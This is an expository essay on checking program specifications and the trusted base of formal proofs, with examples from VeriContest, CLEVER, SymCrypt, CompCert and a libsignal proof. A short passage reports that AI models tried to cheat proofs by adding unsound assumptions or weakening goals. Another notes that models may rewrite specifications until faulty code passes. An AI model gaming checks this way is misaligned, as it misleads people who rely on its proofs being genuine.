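VeriContest checks postconditions with Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small Rust program that takes an input and a proposed answer and returns true or false. The program should return true for every right answer and false for every wrong one. For 17 divided by 5, it should return true for (3, 2) and false for (0, 17), but with the weakened postcondition it returns true for (0, 17).

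Whether the test reveals a missing clause depends on which wrong answers the tester chooses. Changing one number in the right answer (3, 2) always breaks the equation a = b·q + r, so the weakened postcondition would reject every such answer and look complete. But the faulty program with the loop condition `r > b` returns (2, 5) when it divides 15 by 5. The weakened postcondition accepts this answer because it satisfies the equation, which exposes the missing clause.

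Xie and colleagues get wrong answers both by running faulty programs and by changing right answers directly. For each problem, a language model writes five subtly faulty versions of the program, for example with a wrong comparison or a missing edge case, and a standard tool makes further small changes to the code. Outputs that differ from the right answer go into the test set, and directly changed right answers make up the rest. The average problem has about 246 right answers and 2,255 wrong ones.

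Post2Exe could convert 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions, and it found 60 that allowed wrong answers. One was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require the positions to be either −1 or non-negative, so the answer −9 and −8 could satisfy it.

People reviewed the other 152 postconditions, which used features such as unbounded quantifiers, and found 13 more that were incomplete. One difficult case involved making two kinds of burger from given numbers of tomato and cheese slices. The postcondition stated what had to be true if the program returned an answer, but allowed it to return nothing even when a solution existed. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it.

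Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark. This total includes specifications with errors that other reviews found, such as faulty preconditions. The benchmark's problems were short and precisely worded, and people with experience in formal methods had supervised the specifications, so specifications for ordinary software are unlikely to start out better.

Checking a specification against known right answers is useful on its own. A single known answer would have exposed the wrong rounding constant in libcrux's specification. A proof that an independently tested program meets the specification goes further, because it shows that the specification accepts at least one answer for every permitted input. But if a problem has several right answers, the specification may still exclude the others.

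When models have to write the specification themselves, Post2Exe checks the postcondition, and two proofs check the precondition. One proof shows that every input the reference permits is also permitted by the new precondition, and the other shows the reverse. If the tools can't settle a case, people compare the two versions. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models on this task, did as follows with a single attempt at each problem:

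| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.16% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.76% |

The low rate for proofs is already out of date, since agents have now proved every theorem derived from the benchmark. That result depended on translating the specifications into a form Lean could use, which could have introduced errors. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, tests using VeriContest's right and wrong answers confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. Of the other 349, reviewers examined 169 one by one and checked every accepted answer for two more, but they looked at only 40 of the remaining 178. They found no errors. All of these checks compare the translations with VeriContest's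 specifications, so they would not catch a mistake in the originals.

VCG later reached 7.79% for all three tasks on the LeetCode part, against 5.51% for GPT-5.5 in an earlier version of the benchmark. VCG made several repair attempts and GPT-5.5 made none, so the difference in scores doesn't show which is better at writing specifications.

### Changing the program and rerunning the proof

A reviewer can also break the program on purpose and run the checker again. If the checker accepts a changed program that gives wrong answers, the specification is too weak. With the weakened division specification, every proof still succeeds if the reviewer changes `r >= b` to `r > b`, because the invariant a = b·q + r implies the postcondition however early the loop stops. Deleting `q := q + 1` makes the proof fail because the equation no longer holds, so a reviewer who tried only that change would miss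 the weakness.

If a changed program still passes, it is worth checking whether the change affects the program's behavior before blaming the specification. For example, replacing `r >= b` with `r > b - 1` has no effect on integers, so the proof should still hold. A rejection is weaker evidence, because the old loop invariant may not fit the new code.

Old bugs are good changes to test a specification with, because programmers actually made them. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues took six bugs from the Python libraries SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy that the libraries' own tests had missed. For each bug, they modeled the faulty and repaired code in Lean, wrote one specification for both versions, and proved that the repaired version satisfied it and the faulty one did not.

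One of the bugs was in a SymPy function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted input instead of the original input. Given the list 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0 as a derangement, although neither number had moved. The specification requires every candidate the filter accepts to differ from the original input at every position.

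This specification distinguishes the faulty filter from the repaired one, but a filter that rejects every candidate also satisfies it. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to capture only the property that the bug violated. Their six examples are also the clearest of about twenty attempts. A specification that catches a known bug excludes some incorrect code but may still permit other errors.

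### Comparing with a reference specification

An equivalence proof covers every answer, not just the limited number that tests cover. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such proofs, with 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval. A model reads a problem description, writes a specification, and then has to prove it equivalent to a reference specification that the model did not see while writing. The model must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification.

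This makes the reference the standard of correctness. Ye and colleagues object that real projects have no perfect reference to compare with, and CLEVER turned out not to have one either. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports an audit in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 worked through all 161 problems. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80. Thakur and colleagues reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all. Another group had earlier tested the specifications on generated inputs and flagged only 18.

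In Claude's first run, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 59 |
| Error in the reference | 66 |
| Two different but defensible readings | 22 |
| Error in Claude's own specification | 9 |
| Errors in both | 1 |
| Ran out of time | 4 |

Over several runs, Claude wrote a specification the agents judged valid for 98.8% of the problems, but could prove equivalence to the reference for only 41.6%. The higher figure depends on the agents' own judgment, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. In the lower figure, a specification that differs from a faulty reference counts as a failure.

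Better instructions did not remove the differences in reading. For the 105 problems where a specification was still not equivalent to the reference, the researchers asked Claude to write down every admissible reading. It produced 290 specifications, and the 15 that matched the reference covered only 11 of the problems.

Two specifications can also be equivalent merely because no program can satisfy either. CLEVER contained unsatisfiable specifications, and *WybeCoder* (2026) repaired some of them while translating the benchmark for another verifier.

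Yang and colleagues criticize equivalence checks because a weak prover can make a good specification look bad. That was a serious problem in 2025, when the best system completed one of CLEVER's 161 problems from start to finish. The audit's agents completed up to 59 and rarely failed for lack of a proof, so the quality of the reference specification is now the larger weakness of these checks.

Attempting an equivalence proof is still a good way to find mistakes. When the proof fails, a capable agent can usually name an input and an answer that only one of the specifications allows, and somebody then has to decide which specification is wrong. The audit found many of CLEVER's errors this way.

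### Asking about concrete cases

Users can often judge an example, even though most can't judge a formula with three quantifiers. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into checkable specifications, which can range from a few tests to a complete logical contract. One of Lahiri's examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings are easy to formalize, and we can't determine which one the user meant by checking the formulas.

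TiCoder finds such questions automatically. A language model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for inputs for which they produce different outputs. It then shows the user an input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right, wrong or undefined. For the task "find the shared elements from two lists," it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. It keeps the approved examples as tests.

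In a small study using benchmark problems, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and reported less mental effort. The method misses any misunderstanding shared by every candidate program, because the programs then agree and the developer isn't asked about it.

Automatic tests can catch weak specifications that expert reviewers miss. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repetitions. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong," but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automatic check using altered outputs exposed this wrong rating and two others in the same collection.

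### Specifications written by models

A model that writes a specification from a problem description may misread the description. If it also sees the code, it may specify what the code does, even where the code is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested the second case with 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 903 of the programs were wrong. Three models received the problem description and the code, without being told whether the code was correct, and wrote specifications for the verifier Frama-C.

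For a wrong program, a faithful specification should make verification fail. But verification can also fail because the specification is itself wrong, so Wang and colleagues ran the programs on up to 40 test cases with the specification switched on as a run-time check. This showed whether it flagged wrong outputs and left right ones alone. The results for the 903 wrong programs were:

| Model | Faithful specification | Program verified: specification followed the faulty code | Program verified: specification too weak |
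|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

The remaining specifications had a syntax error, were wrong in some other way, or were too complex to classify. The last group includes 303 from GPT-5.5, some of which may well be faithful. The automatic classification agreed only moderately with a human analysis of 150 specifications, so the individual counts are rough.

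Wrong programs passed verification 185 times. In 111 of these cases, Wang and colleagues judged that the model had followed the faulty code when writing the specification. Asking for more clauses would not have prevented this, because a detailed specification can still repeat the code's mistakes.

People might overlook the problem because, for the 500 correct programs, specifications written from the code alone were verified more often. The rate was 22.7% when the models saw only the code and 18.5% when they also saw the description. One description defined the number of cells in a diamond shape step by step, while the program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5, shown only the code, copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the description, it wrote the step-by-step definition, which was closer to the requirement but needed an induction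 that Frama-C's solvers couldn't do. Choosing a specification-writing tool by its verification rate therefore tends to favor tools that copy the code.

Repairing specifications with feedback from the verifier, together with a separate step for analyzing the requirement, raised the share of faithful specifications for wrong programs from 25.0% to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after the repairs than after the analysis step alone. If the code is wrong, verification should fail, and a model that keeps revising the specification until the code passes will end up describing the bug. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current agents might do considerably better.

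Yang and colleagues gave six models the HumanEval descriptions along with correct reference programs, so that faulty code would not influence the results. The models wrote specifications in Rocq. For each problem, another model then tried to prove that the specification was satisfied by each of a set of right answers, 756 on average, and by each of ten wrong answers. A specification counted as good if the proofs succeeded for all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The share of good specifications ranged from 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

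These scores reflect the prover as much as the specifications. Even with human-written specifications, the best prover could handle all the right answers for only 30.49% of the problems, so Gemini's 28.05% was close to the highest score anyone could have expected. Many other attempts failed because of Rocq syntax errors.

Every specification that passed the check for accepting right answers also passed the check for rejecting wrong ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise, but it could also mean that the second check was lenient. A model first judged whether a wrong answer satisfied the specification, and it attempted a proof only if it thought the answer did. The specification therefore passed if the model mistakenly rejected the answer or failed to complete the proof. Post2Exe, which computes whether an answer satisfies a postcondition and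 tests far more wrong answers, found that 7% of the postconditions it could convert were incomplete.

On problems from HumanEval, the best success rate for model-written specifications is 28% when the check requires proofs about test cases, 42% when it requires equivalence to a flawed reference, and 99% when it requires approval by an agent. The models and languages also differ between these results. A claim that a model "writes correct specifications" means little without the method used to check them.

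### An order of work for the reviewer

The cheap checks come first, because some faults make the expensive ones pointless.

1. Read the specification before the code. Check that there is a postcondition and that it restricts every result. For division, this means both q and r.
2. Try the precondition on inputs that people will actually use, including the smallest and largest. If it excludes one of them, the proof doesn't cover that input.
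3. Run the postcondition on known right answers and on many wrong ones. The wrong answers should include the output of plausible faulty programs. If the postcondition can't run, try to prove or refute it for particular cases.
4. Break the program in several ways, preferably with bugs from its own history, and rerun the checker. Examine every broken version that still passes.
5. Try to prove that each input has only one acceptable answer. If this fails, collect examples of inputs with two.
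6. Have someone who has seen the original request, but not the code or the first specification, write a second specification. Try to prove the two equivalent, and collect the cases where they differ. A model can do this, preferably a different one from the model that wrote the first.

Amrollahi and colleagues would add a check on how the formal model represents the running program. For instance, natural numbers in Lean have no upper limit, unlike 64-bit numbers.

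AI agents can do most of this work, but a person has to decide when the work turns up a case that the original request doesn't settle. For division, allowing negative numbers creates such a case. In C, −17 divided by 5 is −3 with remainder −2, while in Python it is −4 with remainder 3. Each convention can be specified precisely, with exactly one answer per input, and a program that follows either one can be proved correct against its specification.

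Two people should look at such cases separately. The reviewers of VeriContest disagreed about 13 preconditions, and all 13 needed correction. They also disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert, and 10 of those were incomplete. Whoever decides should record the decision with the example that prompted it. They should decide without looking up what the program currently returns, since that would turn the specification into a copy of the code.

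## What must be trusted outside the proof

Suppose the division specification describes what people wanted, and every obligation has a proof. The theorem is still about a mathematical description of the program, while the user runs machine instructions on a processor. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the theorem to apply to those instructions and that the proof doesn't establish. It includes the specification and everything in this table:

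| Step | What has to be right | How a mistake could affect the division program |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the proof | The kernel or solver | The checker accepts the faulty loop condition `r > b` |
| Turning code into logic | The translator | The logical version has `r >= b` where the code has `r > b`, so the theorem is about a different program |
| Producing the executable | The compiler, and the extraction tool if there is one | Correct source code becomes machine code that returns the wrong quotient |
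| Calling other code | Assumptions about unproved libraries | The function that reads the input turns 17 into 71 |
| Running the program | The operating system and processor | The operating system interrupts the loop and restores the wrong value of r |

### Numbers that wrap around

A proof about natural numbers doesn't cover 32-bit arithmetic unless the translation into logic models overflow. A 32-bit unsigned number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, and larger results usually wrap around, starting again from 0. The basic division loop is unaffected, because r only falls and q never exceeds a. But the faster version begins by subtracting ten divisors at a time:

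```
while r >= 10*b do
    r := r - 10*b;
    q := q + 10
```

If a is 17 and b is 429,496,730, the program should return quotient 0 and remainder 17. But 10·b is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4. The loop therefore subtracts 4 four times, and the program returns quotient 40 and remainder 1. If b is 2,147,483,648, 10·b wraps around to 0 and the loop never ends.

Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust code into Lean, models overflow. It represents a 32-bit number as a natural number with an upper limit, and it treats any operation that exceeds the limit as a failure. Proving that the loop succeeds then requires proving that 10·b fits in 32 bits. It doesn't fit when the divisor b is large, so the programmer has to restrict b or change the loop.

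*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from real cryptographic code. The function finds the remainder modulo 3329 of any number below 6658, using multiplication instead of division. Given 3330, it multiplies by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 bits, which leaves 1. It then subtracts 1·3329 from 3330 to get the remainder, 1. Lean has to prove that the remainder is right, that the multiplications don't overflow, and that the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and it does so automatically.

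Extraction can introduce the same problem. An optional Rocq setting replaces natural numbers with OCaml's machine integers, which makes the extracted program faster but lets its numbers wrap around.

### Proving the source code: SymCrypt

Ho and colleagues verify parts of Microsoft's SymCrypt library, starting from Rust code written for speed rather than ease of proof. A tool called Charon takes the Rust compiler's intermediate version of the program, and another tool, Aeneas, translates it into Lean. AI agents then prove that the translation meets Lean versions of the published standards.

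Lean checks the agents' proofs, but Ho and colleagues have to trust Charon and Aeneas to translate correctly and the Rust compiler to produce correct machine code. They also trust the Lean kernel, some compiled proof procedures, and the processor, and they rely on callers to meet the preconditions.

Some code has no automatic translation, so people have to describe it by hand. This includes parts of Rust's standard library and the special processor instructions that make cryptography fast. The team wrote models of 122 operations in ordinary Rust, mostly by following the manufacturers' manuals, and wrote axioms for 11. It also compared the models with real processors. This kind of test could have caught libcrux's false axiom about AVX2 multiplication.

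The project has 16,680 lines of Rust and 237,160 lines of Lean. Only 2,827 of the Lean lines are the core specifications and the axioms about processor instructions, but people must also review the theorems about the library's public functions. The published count groups those theorems with lemmas and other definitions in a category of 51,688 lines. The count of 2,827 also leaves out Charon, Aeneas and the Rust compiler. Five of the eight groups of algorithms are experimental, and Microsoft doesn't yet distribute their Rust code as part of SymCrypt.

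Proof attempts exposed errors in existing code, including one in a function that produces the output of a hash algorithm in several pieces. If a piece began in the middle of a 64-bit block, the function overwrote bytes it had just produced. An agent couldn't complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. SymCrypt's engineers found the same bug independently by comparing implementations.

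### Verified compilers

A verified compiler comes with a proof that compilation preserves the program's behavior. CompCert's theorem is roughly that if compilation succeeds, the assembly code does only what the C source permits. This guarantee holds only if the source has no undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. A proof of run-time safety rules out such errors, so by the compiler's theorem, a proof that the source is functionally correct also applies to the assembly code.

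CompCert's theorem starts after parsing and ends before assembly and linking, so the parser, assembler and linker must be trusted. Random testing suggests that this boundary matters. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that such testing had found hundreds of bugs in C compilers, but none of the usual optimization errors in CompCert's verified passes. The problems they did find in CompCert included errors in its unverified front end and a gap in its description of PowerPC processors, which set no limit on a number that has to fit in 16 bits.

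*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed AI agents in parallel and finished the port in about six weeks. It has proofs for all 4,908 recorded obligations and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An early audit was essential because 1,091 theorem statements in the first translation had become `True`, which is trivial to prove.

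Porting CompCert from Rocq to Lean changed which software must be trusted. Lean's kernel replaced Rocq's, and the Lean compiler, Lean's runtime and an ordinary C compiler replaced extraction and the OCaml tools. An unverified C compiler therefore has to compile the verified one. The port also needs a new, unverified converter between the Lean code and CompCert's old parser. There is no proof that the Lean and Rocq versions are equivalent, though they produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs in one set of tests.

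A verified compiler can also change without adding to the trusted base. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours improving the Lean version of CompCert, and programs compiled with the improved version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled with the original CompCert. Users don't have to trust the model's optimizations, because the correctness theorem covers them.

### Proving the binary: AlphaProof Code

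Another way to remove the compiler from the trusted base is to prove the machine code correct. If the compiler turns `r >= b` into the wrong instruction, the proof will fail.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write Lean proofs, to prove properties of libsignal, the library that implements the Signal messaging protocol. The library was compiled for Linux on 64-bit ARM processors (AArch64). The proofs cover how two people set up a secret connection and how their keys change during a conversation. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the properties include protecting messages sent before and after a temporary break-in to a device. The work took four weeks.

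Libnanews reports that the proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides the proof into 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million lines that connect it to the binary's instructions. The summary line of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions only "over three million lines," which may refer to a different count.

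A proof about the binary removes the Rust compiler and any translator like Aeneas from the trusted base, but people must then trust a Lean description of what each instruction does to registers and memory, how system calls work, and how Linux runs a process. A proof about source code also relies on the processor and operating system, but leaves those details to the compiler. A proof about the binary needs them written in Lean, where people can review and test them but can also make mistakes.

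The theorem also covers only one compiled file. An iPhone doesn't run Linux, and an Android phone may run a different build of the same source. For those users, the compiler must still be trusted unless somebody verifies their binaries too. Even a new version of the compiler can change the instructions and require new proofs.

The libsignal proof relies on contracts and assumptions for low-level cryptography. A contract might state that a decryption function recovers the original message when given the right key. Someone still has to prove that the underlying code meets the contract, as the SymCrypt project does for its own functions. Ho and colleagues list Signal among the users of libcrux, the library at the center of the dispute over skipped proofs. If some of the contracts describe libcrux functions, the gaps in libcrux's proofs also affect the libsignal proof. Other assumptions are mathematical,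 such as the assumption that some problem is too hard for an attacker's computer to solve, and nobody knows how to prove those.

DeepMind tested the method by putting two previously fixed bugs back into libsignal. The agents proved each altered version insecure, so the specification is strong enough to exclude these two bugs. The test is weaker evidence that the machine description is correct, since an error there could affect the unaltered and altered versions in the same way. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered.

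*Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, another project that proves statements about compiled code, in this case RISC-V binaries. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq, almost none of which people need to review. The guarantee is narrower than the one for libsignal. When a particular test program calls the library with an input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. People have to trust the descriptions of RISC-V and of single-threaded Linux processes.

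Even when a program runs on a simple machine, a proof about it can rest on a wrong description of the program's environment. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) presents proofs about programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The proofs add no axioms, but some of the theorems assumed that certain system programs had a property that one of them lacked. The author fixed this mistake but found no satisfactory way to rule out others.

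### When the checker is wrong

A bug in a proof checker's kernel can let a false proof through. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. Lean has had bugs too. People are unlikely to run into one by accident, but AI agents make many attempts and benefit from any proof the checker accepts. Ho and colleagues found that the models they used tried to cheat by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goals.

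The main protection is to check the same proof with several independently written kernels. A false proof is then accepted only if every kernel accepts it, which is unlikely unless they share a bug. Lean's developers maintain a public "arena" for comparing kernels, where any disagreement points to a bug in at least one of them. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (2026) is an example of an ordinary project that uses this protection, running Lean's `comparator` tool in a mode that requires every external kernel supplied with Lean to accept the proof.

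Cross-checking is especially important when nobody can read the proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The organization that develops Lean ran the proof through Lean's checker and announced "full confidence" in it the next day.

Some proofs include steps that the kernel doesn't check. Lean's `native_decide` command, for example, compiles a function, runs it, and accepts the result. This makes very large calculations practical, but it adds the Lean compiler, a C compiler and their libraries to the trusted base. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) relies on `native_decide` and demonstrates a risk of using it. Lean doesn't check that the compiled code matches the current definitions, so in a deliberate test with a small example and an outdated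 compiled library, it accepted a proof of `False`.

The project then repeated a sample of its real calculations without the compiled library. It finished 382 of the 744 selected batches, mostly the smaller ones. The same Lean compiler had produced the code for both runs, so this was not an independent check. Using another kernel wouldn't help either, because `native_decide` doesn't produce a full proof for the kernel to check. SymCrypt's proofs also use `native_decide`.

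A faster check may rely on more unchecked assumptions. *AXLE* (2026), which presents a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, explains that its `verify_proof` tool assumes everything already loaded into Lean has passed the kernel. Someone who loads an unchecked statement directly into Lean could get a false proof accepted.

Solver-backed verifiers can shrink their trusted base by having the solver produce a certificate, a record of why a formula is true, which a much smaller program then checks. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built such checkers and proved them correct. The checkers removed the solver Z3 from the trusted base of Verus for the Rust packages tested, and one was as fast as the fastest unverified checker.

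Neither certificates nor extra kernels protect against a wrong description of the processor.

### Timing and other leaks

A functional specification covers only the program's results. The division loop runs q times, so its running time reveals the quotient. An attacker who knows that b is 5 and can tell from the timing that the loop ran three times learns that a is between 15 and 19. This is a serious leak if a is part of a secret key, even though the program meets its specification.

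Replacing the loop with a processor's division instruction may not help, because on some processors the instruction's running time depends on the numbers being divided. Researchers found this weakness in software for Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM. The code divided secret numbers by 3329, and the researchers' KyberSlash attacks used the timing of those divisions to recover secret keys on some devices.

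Cryptographers try to write "constant-time" code, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. SymCrypt's Rust code follows this style, but its proofs don't cover timing. The compiler could turn constant-time source into code that leaks, so Microsoft separately tests the compiled binaries for leaks on Intel-type processors. Even a proof about the binary couldn't rule out a timing leak if the machine description it relies on gives only the result of each instruction, not how long it takes.

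Constant-time code is also easier to get wrong. In FrodoKEM, another encryption method, a function should return 255 if two lists of 16-bit numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. To avoid branching, it combines all the differences into one number and subtracts 1. It should then drop the last 16 bits, but the code dropped only 8, so it returned 1 instead of 0 when the combined difference was 257. The program could therefore return a value that depended on a secret even after a security check had failed. The functional proof exposed this error, but it could not have shown whether the function ran in constant time.

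A proof can cover timing if the specification includes it. Jasmin, a language for writing fast cryptographic code, has a compiler verified in Rocq, and researchers can prove that Jasmin programs resist certain timing attacks.

Code must also erase secrets from memory, but its results don't show whether it has. A compiler may remove an instruction that overwrites a key if the program never reads that memory again. SymCrypt has a special function to prevent this, but the proofs assume that the function sets every element to zero. Even with a verified encryption library, an app could copy every message to someone else before encrypting it.

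### Does the regress of trust ever end?

Every attempt to reduce the trusted base seems to require trusting something else. A verified compiler needs an unverified compiler to build it, and a proof about machine code needs a correct description of the machine. Even when Sozeau and colleagues used Rocq to prove a checker for most of Rocq's logic correct, they had to assume a property of the logic that implies its consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

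No proof can remove all trust, but in practice it also matters how much people have to review and how hard it is to review well. A better measure of the amount is its length relative to the code that people would otherwise review. SymCrypt's core specifications and axioms are about a sixth as long as its Rust code. They also follow the published standards as closely as possible, so reviewers can compare them with the standards side by side. Comparing 26,000 trusted lines with the 6.5 million lines of proof they support is misleading, because without the proof nobody would have had to review those 6.5 million lines.

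The libsignal proof has about nine times as many trusted lines as SymCrypt's core. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 130 hours to read them, compared with about 14 for SymCrypt's. But the libsignal lines include a machine description, which is trusted in place of a compiler that has millions of lines of code. Much of the description could also be used for other programs. The more projects use it, the more likely somebody is to find its mistakes, although each mistake then affects more projects.

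Verification also depends on how people choose what to review. DeepMind's experts reviewed every specification, and agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for a second look by a person. If the agents missed a faulty definition, people would probably miss it in the second review too.

A small trusted base can still contain mistakes, as libcrux's specification did. But a reviewer is more likely to find a mistake in a few thousand lines than in a whole compiler, so shrinking the trusted base is worthwhile even though something must always be trusted without proof.

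Testing the trusted base is also useful, because a test uses the real compiler and processor rather than a description of them. A quick run of the faster division program with a = 17 and b = 429,496,730 would return a quotient of 40 instead of 0, showing that the proof did not account for overflow.

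## Code from a learned generator: which obligations remain

A learned code generator is a trained model, usually a large language model, that writes programs from a description or a specification. Suppose a generator receives the division specification and returns the subtraction loop with the condition `r >= b` and a suitable invariant. Its developers may have trained it on thousands of specifications to produce this kind of program. What is left to prove?

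The entry, preservation, exit and termination obligations all remain when a learned generator writes the code. A verifier computes them only from the program, its annotations and the specification, so they don't depend on who wrote the code. If the model had written `r > b` as the loop condition, the exit obligation would be to prove that r ≤ b implies r < b, which is false when r = b.

Once a checker has accepted a complete proof, it doesn't matter that the program came from a model that often makes mistakes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, concludes that users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker, not the model. Users also have to trust the processor and the operating system, as they do with code written by people.

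Knowing who or what wrote a program can still help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it doesn't remove any proof obligations. A weak model's program is more likely to have false obligations than a strong model's, and models and people tend to make different mistakes.

### A long record of success

One objection is that a generator with a long record of correct programs deserves some credit. Suppose it has written 3,000 programs, all correct. If it gets a fraction ε of programs wrong, and the tasks are independent and of the same kind, the probability of such a record is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for ε = 0.1%. The record therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1%.

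A generator's track record is useful evidence, and for a script that renames photos it may be enough. But a bound of 0.1% on the error rate still allows 1,000 faulty programs in a million, and the record doesn't show which ones. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the record. If people give the generator harder tasks, or its developer releases a new version, the old record is much weaker evidence.

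The record also depends on how people judged each program correct. If they used tests, some of the successes may be undetected failures. Amrollahi and colleagues describe how this happened with well-known benchmarks. When researchers added more tests to HumanEval, about a third of the previously passing solutions failed. An audit of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of bug fixes for real Python projects, flagged 55% of the supposedly successful fixes it examined as suspicious.

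Human authors with excellent records have the same problem. The binary search in Java's standard library found the middle of a range by computing `(lo + hi) / 2`, which overflows when the two numbers are large enough. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that this bug survived for nearly a decade. The proof obligation that `lo + hi` fits in the available bits was false all that time, despite the library's reputation and millions of users.

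A generator's good record is a reason to choose it over another and to expect that most of the open obligations for its code are true, but each one stays open until somebody proves it.

### Four kinds of fit

People say that a program "fits" its specification on the strength of very different evidence:

1. The program gives the right answer for particular examples, such as 17 divided by 5.
2. It satisfies the specification on a sample of inputs. Somebody runs it on random pairs and evaluates the postcondition on each result, so nobody has to know the right answers in advance.
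3. It satisfies the specification on every input up to some size.
4. It satisfies the specification on every permitted input, and a checker has accepted a proof of this.

The formula for a generator's record also applies to random tests of one program. If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the program fails on at most about 0.1% of inputs drawn the same way. For a program that takes two 32-bit inputs, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, so if the tests sampled them uniformly, the program could still fail on about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ of them. Testing every pair at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

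The division program with the condition `r > b` shows how many wrong answers a program can give while its failure rate stays below such a bound. It is wrong whenever a is a positive multiple of b, which is true of about 9.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs of 32-bit numbers, or roughly one in 190 million. If the tester picks pairs uniformly at random, 3,000 tests will miss the fault more than 99.99% of the time.

The 0.1% bound holds for inputs drawn uniformly at random, but users often enter exact multiples, as when they convert 120 minutes into hours or 500 cents into euros. The bound therefore doesn't apply to their inputs, and it applies even less to those of attackers, who look for inputs that fail.

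In this case, testing about 580 million random pairs would give a 95% chance of hitting the fault, and a computer can run that many within minutes. Checking every small input works even better, because there are only 65,280 permitted pairs with both numbers below 256, and the program fails on 1 divided by 1.

But testing only small inputs misses other faults. The faster division program, which starts by subtracting ten times the divisor b at each step, is correct for all 65,280 of those pairs. It fails only when 10·b overflows 32 bits. This overflow occurs for about 90% of 32-bit divisors, and the program then gives a wrong answer or runs forever for about half of all values of a. A handful of random 32-bit pairs would almost certainly expose the fault.

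| Evidence | Loop with `r > b` | Faster program with 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples: 17 by 5, 23 by 4, 100 by 7, 0 by 3 | Passes | Passes |
| 3,000 random 32-bit pairs | Almost certainly passes | Almost certainly fails |
| Every permitted pair below 256 | Fails | Passes |
| Attempted proof for all 32-bit inputs | Exit obligation is false | Overflow obligation is false |

Some verification tools give only the third kind of evidence. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses one of them, Alive2, which uses a solver to compare code before and after an optimization in LLVM, the software many compilers are built on. Alive2 unrolls a loop to a fixed depth and leaves any later passes unchecked. For the division loop, a depth of 3 would cover 17 divided by 5, but not 23 divided by 4, which needs 5 passes. Alive2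 also checks one number width at a time, so a result for 32 bits doesn't cover 64 bits.

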